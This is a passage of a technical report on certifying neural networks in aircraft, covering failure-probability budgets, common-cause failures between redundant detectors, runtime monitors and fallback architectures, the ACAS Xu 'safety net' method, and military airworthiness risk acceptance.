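Pai's study works through the whole calculation for one network, from the hazard to the number of test images. The network detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew if the aircraft approaches one. A malfunction of the warning is classified as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree contains the basic event "malfunction of sign detection", which covers insufficient performance, not broken hardware. Its share of the failure budget is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

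The system collects 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the misses are independent and each has probability m, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. A miss rate of 12.4% per image just meets the target. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. An earlier assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues had used a rougher formula and allowed 19% with five detections. By Pai's formula, that gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

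So a network that misses one image in ten could be good enough, which seems lenient compared with the 10⁻⁹ usually discussed. To check that the miss rate stays between 10% and 12.4%, Pai uses half the difference, 1.2 percentage points, as the tolerance in Hoeffding's inequality. The check requires 26,393 independent samples if a 0.1% chance of being wrong is allowed.

The weak point is again the assumption of independence, since consecutive images of one sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Pai argues that the assumption only serves to set the requirements, which the company must verify on real image sequences. A network that detects nine signs in every image and never detects the tenth also has a miss rate of 10% per image, but it fails for one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. The requirement per image is therefore useful as a goal for the developers, but the safety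 evidence has to come from counting missed signs. By the rule of three, showing that the target is met takes 15,000 independent signs without a miss. Pai also leaves out false alarms and disturbed images, and says this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

### Two channels and the same glider

If one network isn't reliable enough, the natural idea is to install two. Suppose each of two detectors fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in any hour. If they are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻⁸. But if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the probability is

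0.1 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁵

The second detector has made the system only ten times better, instead of 10,000 times. Most of the remaining failures are shared by both detectors, so reducing the independent failures is almost useless. For the pair to come near 10⁻⁸, no more than about one failure in 10,000 could be shared.

Common-cause analysis searches for such shared causes. Engineers check whether both channels could be damaged by a local event, such as a leak or a fire, or by an outside event, such as a bird strike or lightning. They also check whether both contain the same design or manufacturing mistake. Two traffic detectors might share a windscreen, a power supply and a compiler, and both might face a low sun. Because they are learned, they might also share training images, the people who labelled them, and a larger network that both were trained from. Luettig and colleagues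 required dissimilar, redundant parts for emergency lighting after their hazard assessment, but giving two detectors different network structures removes none of these shared causes.

Even networks with nothing in common can fail together, because some images are hard for any network. Suppose that 1% of images show an aircraft against a bright cloud, that a newly trained network misses each of these with a probability of 10%, and that it misses no others. Its average miss rate is then 0.1%. Independence would predict that two such networks both miss one image in a million. In fact both miss

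0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

or one in 10,000. When one network misses an aircraft, the other misses it too in a tenth of cases, although the developers trained them completely separately. In general, the probability of a joint miss is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty across images, so it equals the independent figure only if all images are equally hard.

Experiments support this. In the best known, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and that the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared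 which images different trained networks got wrong. The networks made errors on the same images much more often than chance would explain, even when their structures differed. They had all learned from the same large image collection, so the study does not show how much training on separate data would help. Neither experiment gives a percentage that a company could use for two traffic detectors.

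EASA expects applicants who rely on redundancy to check that the errors of the two items are uncorrelated. A company can run two redundant networks on the same 10,000 independent encounters. If each misses 100, independence predicts one joint miss, and ten joint misses would mean that the networks share a tenth of their misses. This check works while failures are frequent. Butler and Finelli point out that if each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and both fail together at 10⁻⁵ per hour, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure. The company might then assume independence and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

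Some shared causes are conditions rather than faults, and fault trees handle these poorly. Putze, Koopmann and Neurohr (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, compare fault trees with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and carry conditional probabilities. Their application is automated driving, but the idea suits the traffic detector. Suppose the sun is low in 5% of encounters. The network then misses 20% of aircraft instead of 1%, and the pilot overlooks 60% instead of 20%. Across all encounters, the network misses 1.95% and the pilot 22%, so an AND gate that treats them as independent gives 0.43%. Calculating the two conditions separately gives

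0.05 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.79%

which is nearly twice as much. The diagram also lets engineers estimate what a sun visor or a restriction on flying towards the sun would change. Putze and colleagues propose measures of such causal influence, because a mere correlation between sun and misses would not be enough to choose a remedy. The method needs a probability for every combination of causes, however, and part of those numbers has to come from experts.

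### The evidence that NASA's researchers ask for

Agogino and colleagues wrote their 2024 report to help the FAA and the standards committees decide what evidence an applicant should submit for a network that has finished learning. The applicant has to show that the component does what the aircraft needs and does not contribute to a failure condition. They group the evidence into six areas.

| Area | Evidence | For a traffic detector |
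|---|---|---|
| Operating context | An ODD that traces to the system's operating conditions and includes extreme values and combinations | Distance, sun, cloud and type of aircraft |
| Requirements | A complete and consistent set, with error limits that follow from the safety target | Permitted missed aircraft per hour |
| Data | Relevant, accurate and complete data in realistic proportions | Gliders as common as in the intended airspace |
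| Performance | Measures that relate to the hazard, checked again after each conversion of the network | Missed encounters, not only missed images |
| Architecture | A design that keeps unsuitable inputs away from the network | Rejection of blurred images |
| Verification | Tests, proofs and searches for failures | Simulated encounters that a program makes steadily harder |

Much of this overlaps with learning assurance. Agogino and colleagues write that the usual performance measures for networks "do not readily relate to safety objectives". For example, a detector's average precision can rise because it finds more airliners, even if it still misses gliders. They therefore want an analysis that connects each measure to the requirements of the component and of the system around it. They would also set limits on the measures so that the component violates its requirements less often than its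 safety target allows.

Given a distribution of inputs, a program can compute a failure probability directly, without test images. It translates the network into a logical formula and counts the inputs for which the output is wrong. This method cannot yet handle a camera-based detector, for the same reasons that led Cofer to exclude vision networks.

The report leaves the question of how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality to a future revision. An authority may therefore have to approve a detector based on an estimated failure rate and refine that estimate with data from service. EASA already expects companies to decide before approval which data to record in operation, and which thresholds would show that their assumptions no longer hold. A fleet of 500 small aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours in two years, enough to support a failure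 rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour if no failures occurred. However, the detector's records would not show a glider it missed, so the company would also need pilot reports or data from another sensor.

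## System architectures that contain a network's errors

If a company cannot show that a network is right often enough, it can limit the harm that a wrong answer does. Engineers did this with complicated conventional software long before neural networks became a concern. In the Simplex architecture, a complex program controls the aircraft while a simpler, thoroughly verified program is ready to take over. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 conference paper and quote Lui Sha's later summary of the idea, using "simplicity to control complexity".

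Containing a learned component's errors requires a separate runtime monitor that rejects doubtful outputs and a fallback for the aircraft to use after a rejection.

### What a monitor can notice

| What the monitor checks | What it needs | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range | Limits for each input | Wrong answers to inputs within the limits | A harmless value just outside a limit |
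| Unfamiliar input | A score for how unusual an input is | Familiar-looking inputs that the network gets wrong | A new scene that the network handles well |
| Implausible output | A rule for which outputs are possible or safe | Wrong answers that look reasonable | A real but abrupt change |
| Operating conditions, through a separate sensor | Knowledge of which conditions harm the network | Conditions that nobody listed | Poor light in which the network would have coped |

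The range check on the helicopter weight estimator is the easiest kind of monitor to build. Recognising unfamiliar inputs is much harder, and developers often train a second model to do it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), a paper from BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA, points out that the monitor is supposed to compensate for weak evidence about the network, but the evidence about a learned monitor is weak in the same way.

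The monitor also has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones that may look like them. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis from ETH Zürich, notes that simple methods often give the two groups overlapping scores. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones. A threshold that rejects only 1% of the familiar inputs would catch 37% of the unfamiliar ones. To catch 99% of the unfamiliar inputs, the monitor would have to reject 63% of the familiar ones.

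Even the definition of an unfamiliar input is unclear. If the training images show a low sun only over dry runways and a high sun only over wet ones, an image of a low sun over a wet runway combines familiar features in a new way. Valentin asks whether a monitor should reject such an input even if the network performs well on it.

Developers could use the network's own confidence instead, but the LED classifier was usually completely confident when it mistook electric motors for LEDs. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering for critical systems, cites evidence that uncertainty estimates get worse as inputs differ more from the training data, which is when a check matters most.

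A monitor that checks a network's outputs does not need to determine whether the input is familiar to the network. A runway cannot move 200 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so the monitor can safely reject a detection that jumps that far. However, this check would miss a detector that steadily tracked a taxiway instead of the runway, because the detected position would not jump.

### What a false alarm costs

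A monitor that checks ten images a second and has a false alarm rate of 1% per image raises six false alarms a minute. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 37% of the unfamiliar images, only about one alarm in 28 is real. Engineers can require several rejections in a row before the system reacts, but this also delays its reaction to real errors.

The consequences of an alarm depend on the fallback. If a monitor rejects an estimate of the helicopter's weight, the crew can return to the usual pessimistic sum. If a monitor rejects the runway position during an automatic landing, the aircraft may have to abandon the approach, which uses fuel and adds to the crew's workload.

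Fenn and colleagues discuss a method from self-driving cars that makes some false alarms less disruptive. If an estimate is too uncertain, the system replaces it with a worst-case value. For example, a terrain warning system could assume that the helicopter is at its maximum take-off weight, so a false alarm about the weight estimate would cause only some unnecessary terrain warnings. The method requires trustworthy uncertainty estimates and a value known to be cautious. A runway's position has no such value, because an error to the left is as dangerous as one to the right.

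Some versions of the method also accept more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues think this is unlikely to be acceptable for critical aircraft functions, because aviation's fail-safe principles call for margins against unforeseen circumstances.

### A backup that takes over in time

The backup does not have to perform as well as the network. It may only need to hold the aircraft level or climb away from the ground, but it must be safe wherever the monitor might switch to it. If the monitor often rejects the network's output, the backup will fly the aircraft often, and a crude emergency function may no longer be acceptable.

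The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 metres per second. The backup needs half a second to respond and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 40 metres per second squared. Before the aircraft stops sinking, it loses

100 · 0.5 + 100² / (2 · 40) = 175 metres

A monitor that triggers at 150 metres is therefore too late. Triggering one second earlier would add 100 metres of margin, but it would also interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose.

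If the monitor used the same threshold for taking control from the network and for returning it, the aircraft could stay near that threshold and control could switch back and forth many times a minute. Engineers call this chattering, and they can prevent it by returning control only when the aircraft is well inside the safe region.

### Comparing dissimilar channels

Engineers can judge a network by comparing its output with that of another channel. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), most aircraft have three or four redundant channels and identify a failed one by voting. With only two channels, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel is correct.

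Comparing the outputs of two channels cannot reveal an error when both make the same one, so a second channel that works on a different principle, such as a radio receiver beside a camera, gives better protection than a second network. Comparison also makes the function less available, because the system has to use a fallback whenever the channels disagree. If each channel is wrong 1% of the time and they are never wrong together, they disagree 2% of the time.

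### How a monitor lowers the network's DAL

If a network alone guided an automatic landing, a wrong runway position could cause a crash. The network would therefore need DAL A, which the draft industry standard does not cover.

Existing practice offers a way around this. For conventional software, a company can develop the monitor and the backup to DAL A and the complicated function only to DAL C, because a wrong output is dangerous only if the monitor also misses it. Fenn and colleagues list what current practice would require if the complicated function were a network:

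- The company develops the network to at least DAL C.
- The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the network, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network can make the monitor fail.

They think separating the two could achieve the last of these, but are unsure whether the others are feasible. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor can miss at most one such error in a million. A check against trusted position data might conceivably achieve that, but a familiarity score that misses 63% of unfamiliar images could not.

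A company can take credit for the architecture only once. If it has already lowered the landing system's DAL because a separate system can take over, it cannot use the monitor to justify lowering the network's level again.

The reduction depends on the monitor's independence, which is easy to lose. A developer might feed the monitor the same scaled inputs as the network to avoid scaling them twice. If the DAL C scaling software contains a wrong altitude limit, the monitor and the network both receive the same wrong number. The developer must either develop that software to DAL A or give the monitor its own input.

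The monitor and the network can share knowledge in the same way. If the monitor switches to the backup in low sun because the network's developers found that the network performs badly in those conditions, a DAL A function relies on a finding from DAL C work. Separate sensors help keep the monitor independent, but they may be worse than the network's. Fenn and colleagues cite a proposal that, for this reason, would have monitors use the network's sensors, making them less independent.

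### A standard for runtime assurance

The industry standard for such architectures is F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM published in 2017. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, calls the approach runtime assurance and presents it as an alternative to showing at design time that a complex function is safe. ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind but says it may also apply to aspects of crewed aircraft.

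An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which function is in control, and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe. All of these need the assurance level of the function they protect. Nagarajan and colleagues, a group that helped revise the standard and includes an FAA specialist, explain how a company decides where the complex function may operate. At every operating point, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the company has to develop it or prohibit operation at that point.

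The monitor may check the complex function itself or only the aircraft. When a network flies the aircraft, checking only the aircraft is much simpler, because the monitor can work without needing to determine what the network should have done. It can intervene when the aircraft banks too steeply or approaches the edge of its permitted area. In one example from the standard, an autopilot keeps learning in flight, and a recovery function takes over if it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre. The pilot can also disconnect the autopilot as a second line of defence.

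F3269 allows a complex function without any accepted assurance, while the practice Fenn and colleagues describe would require at least DAL C for that function under a DAL A monitor. The revision is also meant to let companies upgrade the complex function with few changes to the approval. That would suit networks, which developers retrain often, but it is justified only if the monitor catches the new version's errors.

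### The system that catches the pilot's errors

The best working precedent for runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning. It protects fighter pilots who lose consciousness or don't notice that they are about to hit the ground. In runtime assurance terms, the pilot is the complex function that nobody can verify, and the software is the monitor and backup.

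AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin and NASA. It compares the aircraft's satellite position and predicted path with a digital terrain map, and starts a recovery at the last instant. According to the defence publisher Janes, it first prompts the pilot to act, and it returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a company-sponsored article in Defense One, explains that the pilot can override the system.

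Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, which Auto GCAS is meant to prevent. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The F-35 has had it since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

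Auto GCAS can work without a model of the pilot because the risk of hitting the ground depends on the aircraft's position, its speed and the terrain, all of which the system can obtain independently. The same arrangement could protect an aircraft from a network that steers it. It would help less with a perception network, because a monitor cannot calculate from the aircraft's motion whether the network has missed a glider in the camera image.

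### A table too large for the aircraft

Some networks replace something that engineers already trust, which allows stronger protection. The main example is ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems intended to succeed TCAS II, which often gives unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns.

The developers divided encounters into discrete states, such as a given distance, direction and speed. They used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to score each possible advisory in each state. On board, the program looks up these scores in tables and issues the highest-scoring advisory. Even after heavy reduction, the table for turns exceeds 2 GB, and an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to use it. A current flight management computer has about 512 MB.

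Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (2017) describes networks that need less than 3 MB, but states that the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work cannot prove that a network has no faults. Later studies calculated which positions the aircraft could reach if they followed a network's advice. With this approach, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified simplified horizontal and vertical systems. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found that an early ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe, so verifying one network evidently does not show that another is safe.

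### Storing every mistake

In the DLR study *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) left the network's mistakes in place and stored the correct answers alongside it. They used the same two simplified systems, whose tables are public.

The horizontal system has 40 small networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories, and the vertical system has nine, one for each previous advisory. The networks learned only which advisory has the highest score, not the scores. The team trained and tested them on the complete table. Testing on the training data is normally a serious mistake, but these networks only have to memorise a known table, so there are no unseen cases for a separate test set to represent.

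A program then ran the networks on every grid point and compared their advice with the table. It stored each point where the two differed, together with the correct advisory, in a list of exceptions called the safety net. In operation, the system rounds the encounter to the nearest grid point and issues the stored advisory if that point is in the list. Otherwise, it runs the network.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
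|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the safety net | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point. A less accurate network needs more exceptions, but it can't make the advice at those points wrong. An ordinary processor computed each advisory in less than 50 microseconds, and ACAS X needs only one per second.

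### How well this fits EASA's objectives

Christensen and colleagues match the method to 11 of the objectives in EASA's concept paper. For the objective that requires a bound on generalisation, they claim a gap of exactly zero rather than a statistical bound, because they have checked every possible input. The same check serves as verification against requirements, since the table defines the correct advisory for every point.

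This is much stronger evidence than a test set could provide, but the match is the team's own assessment, and it depends on rounding each encounter to the nearest grid point. Real encounters almost never fall exactly on one. The horizontal grid has neighbouring points at 5,000 and 7,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder at 6,100 feet as if it were at 7,000 and one at 5,900 feet as if it were at 5,000. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 200 feet per second each close that 200-foot gap in half a second, and the assumed distance jumps by 2,000 feet.

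Rounding ensures that the network receives only inputs that have been checked, which is why *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed it for ACAS Xu. But the original system interpolates the scores between neighbouring grid points, so a system that rounds can give different advice for the same encounter. MathWorks, whose software includes a worked ACAS Xu example, warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions. The team leaves a guarantee for the space between grid points to future work.

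An applicant would also have to repeat the check with the installed version of the networks, because a rounding difference like the one in the weight estimator could change the advisory at a point where two options score almost equally, and that point would not be among the exceptions. The argument also shows only that the system matches its table, so the system will repeat any bad advice in the table.

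### What the saving is measured against

The reason to use a network here is to save memory. Christensen and colleagues report that, compared with the full table of at least 4 GiB, their horizontal system reduces memory by almost three orders of magnitude and their vertical system by slightly more than one. But the full table covers far more situations. For example, the simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the real one must handle speeds from 0 to 600 knots.

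A fairer comparison is with a plain array that lists the correct advisory for every point on the same grid. The array can omit the scores because the safety net does not store them either.

| Method | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Safety net as published | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Safety net with denser storage | About 3.3 MiB | About 20 MiB |
| Plain array, one byte per advisory | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
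| Plain array, three or four bits per advisory | 0.77 MiB | 17.4 MiB |

The published safety nets are therefore 2.3 and 6.4 times as large as the simple array. The horizontal networks alone take more memory than the whole array. The team estimates that denser storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the one-byte array, but packing the array more tightly makes it the smaller of the two again. There is no reason to use a network at this size, because the array takes less memory, gives the right advisory at every grid point, and could be certified as ordinary data, without learning assurance.

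The full system might provide one. The team estimates that it would have about 1.2 billion states per horizontal subsystem, instead of 53,792. With 40 subsystems, an array would take about 17 GiB even at three bits per advisory. If the networks were again right at 99.65% of the points, the safety net would need about 3.3 GiB for the exceptions, which is about a fifth of the array's size but still too much for a computer with 512 MB. Nobody knows whether networks would do as well on the more complicated table, and Christensen and colleagues say that the sizes they give are not estimates for a real product. Their study is good evidence that a company could verify such a network, but it does not show that the network would save memory.

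### Proving whole regions instead of points

In 2021, a team that included Airbus and ONERA designed a similar hybrid, described in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the space between the table's grid points into boxes. For each box, verification programs tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it matched one the table gives at a corner. If the proof failed, the system would use the table's values for that box.

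This covers encounters between the grid points, which the DLR check does not. Where the corners disagree, the requirement is looser because the network may choose any of their advisories, but the table does not specify which is right there. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, a follow-up paper, builds an assurance case for the design. Its central argument is that the table is the specification, so showing that the network agrees with the table amounts to verifying the network against its requirements.

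Proofs take much longer than single evaluations of a network. The team fixed both speeds and considered only encounters in which the aircraft were already at similar altitudes, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast method settled many of them in about a quarter of an hour, but slower solvers needed two days or more for the rest. The complete space has about 37 billion boxes, which would take one computer more than 600 years at the same average speed, although many computers could share the work. By contrast, checking the 48 billion points of a full horizontal system at 20 microseconds each would take one computer 11 days.

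### Why a camera cannot have a safety net

A safety net requires a finite list of inputs and the correct answer for each. The collision avoidance table provides both, but no such table exists for runway images, and there are too many possible images to list. A grey image of only 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions. Rounding every pixel to black or white would still leave about 10³⁰⁸ and could erase the runway markings.

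Engineers can still limit a camera's errors if another source provides some of the same information. For example, a monitor in a landing system could compare the detected runway with the aircraft's satellite position and a map of the airport, much as Auto GCAS does with terrain, and reject any detection more than 50 metres off. The monitor would not need to process the image. But many runways are about 45 metres wide, so an aircraft following a detection that passed this check could still land on the grass. A tighter limit would need a position almost as accurate as the camera's, and if the satellite signal failed, the monitor would have nothing to check the camera against when the aircraft was most dependent on the camera.

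## Military airworthiness and industrial machinery

A civil authority would probably refuse an automatic landing system that loses its monitor whenever the satellite signal fails. A military authority could let the same system fly if a sufficiently senior official accepted the risk. The manufacturer of an industrial machine declares that it is safe, but for some designs an outside body has to check it first.

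### Who approves a military aircraft

EASA's legislation excludes military aircraft, so each European country regulates its own. In the United States, each military department has an airworthiness authority, led by a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank. The *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) requires the organisation that assesses an aircraft to be independent of the programme that buys it, although the government is still the customer, the operator and the regulator.

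The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), a 2022 instruction, since amended, describes the airworthiness process. A programme's chief engineer selects the aircraft's applicable criteria from the handbook MIL-HDBK-516, and the Air Force's technical airworthiness authority approves the selection. The programme then gathers evidence for each criterion, and independent specialists assess it. A new edition of the instruction appeared on 30 June 2025, according to a memorandum from the Air Force Test Center.

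The handbook's criteria range from structures to software and apply to all types of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. ANSI's catalogue entry for version C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, describes the handbook as guidance that cannot be cited as a requirement. The criteria become binding when the authority approves them for a particular aircraft, so a programme can adapt them to a learned component without a change in the law.

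MIL-HDBK-516D, the US Air Force's handbook of airworthiness certification criteria, replaced version C on 29 May 2026. According to a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), the new version separates the checks a programme needs before flight testing from those it can finish afterwards, before operations. This could suit learned components, because some of the data needed to judge them can only come from flying.

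### Accepting a risk instead of removing it

If an aircraft does not meet an airworthiness criterion, the Air Force treats the gap as a possible hazard. The programme must remove the hazard or have the appropriate official accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. The programme grades that risk using MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's system safety standard. The current version is Change 1 of September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

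A presentation published by the defence industry association NDIA reproduces the standard's matrix. The probabilities below are the standard's example values over the life of one item.

| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 10⁻¹) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (10⁻² to 10⁻¹) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
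| Occasional (10⁻³ to 10⁻²) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 10⁻⁶) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" has a broader meaning here than in civil aviation. It includes a single death or a loss of at least $10 million, so destroying a drone worth that much counts even if no one is hurt.

Under the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), the service's head of acquisition accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. Suppose a fault that would destroy an aircraft and kill its crew has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Over a life of 8,000 flight hours the probability is 8 × 10⁻⁴, which counts as "remote" in the risk matrix, so the risk is serious and a programme executive officer could accept it. A fault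 at the civil limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a hundred times lower, would fall in the same category, because that category spans a factor of a thousand. The Air Force uses its own version of the matrix for airworthiness, so its boundaries may differ.

In civil aviation, the FAA can also grant an exemption, but the applicant has to explain why it would be in the public interest and would not reduce safety. An urgent need for the aircraft would not be enough. The military policy, by contrast, lets commanders fly missions with "practical risk mitigation measures" if there is no time for an assessment.

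The accepted risks also affect which approval an aircraft gets. A Military Type Certificate covers a design that substantially meets its criteria, usually with only low or medium risks remaining. A Military Flight Release covers a riskier design for a limited period, such as a test campaign. Until 2024, programmes often had to seek acceptance of their design risks several times during testing. The Air Force then reduced this to a single acceptance before first flight, with test officials managing the risks that arise during the tests.

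This arrangement makes one person answerable for each risk, and it lets the military gain operating experience that a civil applicant could not easily obtain. The engineers who assess the risk are independent, but the official who accepts it belongs to the chain of command that wants the aircraft. To compensate, the US Air Force (2023) requires one of its centres to keep a database of accepted high and serious risks that its safety offices can inspect.

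### What the official would be signing

An official can make an informed decision only if someone can estimate the risk. For the aircraft above, the boundary between a serious and a high risk is 10⁻³ per lifetime, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a network's failure rate is below that boundary would take about 24 million hours without a failure. Although the military can accept a larger risk than a civil authority would, it has no better way to measure that risk.

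For software, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* avoids the problem in much the same way as DO-178C. Engineers combine the severity of a possible accident and the software's degree of control, from full autonomy to no effect on safety, into a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software. A network that steers the aircraft by itself and could cause a catastrophic accident has index 1, so engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety.

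Analysing a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour. Under DO-178C, an unmet objective leaves the applicant without a recognised means of compliance. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, if the work required at software criticality index 1 is incomplete, the programme manager must either fund its completion or prepare a case for accepting a high risk. The risk is rated high by convention because evidence is missing, without anyone having measured the network's failure rate. This gives a learned component a route to approval, and the gap in evidence remains clear as long as the official accepting the risk understands why it was rated high.

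The US Air Force's brief advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), warns that neural networks and similar designs typically do not meet all the software criteria in section 15 of the handbook. It says that programmes may need special architectures and adapted criteria, but does not specify either, and recommends consulting the airworthiness specialists early. It also describes machine learning as non-deterministic, which is misleading for a network that has stopped learning. The advisory applies to every version of the handbook, and Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* still lists it as current.

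### Two military products on paper

Airbus Defence and Space engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart have made the most specific public attempt to apply learning assurance to military products. Their paper, *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, presented at the German aerospace congress in 2025, takes two invented systems through the first half of the W-shaped process, using a draft of the industry standard ARP6983.

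The first system helps a tanker aircraft refuel others in flight. A neural network finds the receiving aircraft, an F-15 or an F-16, in images from the tanker's cameras. The team rated the worst effect of an error as minor, which gives DAL D. The team then turned each operating condition into a requirement for the data. For example, "clear and cloudy sky" became four lighting conditions (sunny and cloudy mornings and afternoons), with 25% of the images required from each.

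Writing the requirements this precisely makes them easy to criticise, which is a good argument for the process. The four conditions omit night. Another requirement sorts images by average brightness, which cannot distinguish a morning from an equally bright afternoon. A third allows each image in only one dataset, but neighbouring frames of the same video could still appear in both the training and test data. Giving each condition an equal share of the data also makes the data unrepresentative unless the conditions are equally common in practice.

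The second system recognises military objects in infrared images from a drone and passes the results to a human operator. The team assigned it DAL E, because its errors would not endanger the aircraft. A DAL reflects only effects on flight safety, so it does not address the consequences on the ground of a wrong identification. De Cacqueray and colleagues recommend learning assurance anyway, since the mission depends on the system.

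A more serious gap in the published requirements is that the data requirement for the learned component does not list desert. At system level, the drone must work in deserts, mountains, cities, forests and coastal areas. The more detailed requirement for the learned component lists snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and cities, and the data must contain 20% of each. Desert is missing unless "rocks" is meant to cover it. The examples are only illustrations, but a real dataset could meet such a requirement in full and contain no desert data. Tracing each operating condition to the data would reveal the omission, and this can be done even though nobody can trace the weights.

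### Secrets, scarce data and an opponent

De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the civil process is highly relevant to military products. Their examples test the process only mildly, because DAL D and E have the fewest requirements, and the difficulties they identify are more informative.

The first problem is secrecy, because a customer may not be allowed to tell the manufacturer where and how it will use the aircraft. The manufacturer then writes an incomplete or wrong operational design domain (ODD), collects data to match, and tests the network against the wrong conditions. Secrecy also makes real images scarce. The team suggests involving the customer in the training and filling gaps with synthetic images. Only customer involvement can supply the missing information about how the aircraft will be used, because the people who generate synthetic images also need to know the operating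 conditions.

The second difficulty is an opponent who changes those conditions deliberately, for instance with decoys or infrared jammers. Worst-case robustness therefore matters more here than in civil aviation. A miss rate measured on last year's images also no longer reliably predicts the miss rate in use if the opponent studies the system and chooses situations where it performs badly. The team would put decoys in 10% of the ordinary images and in 40% of a separate robustness test set, but it can only include known decoys.

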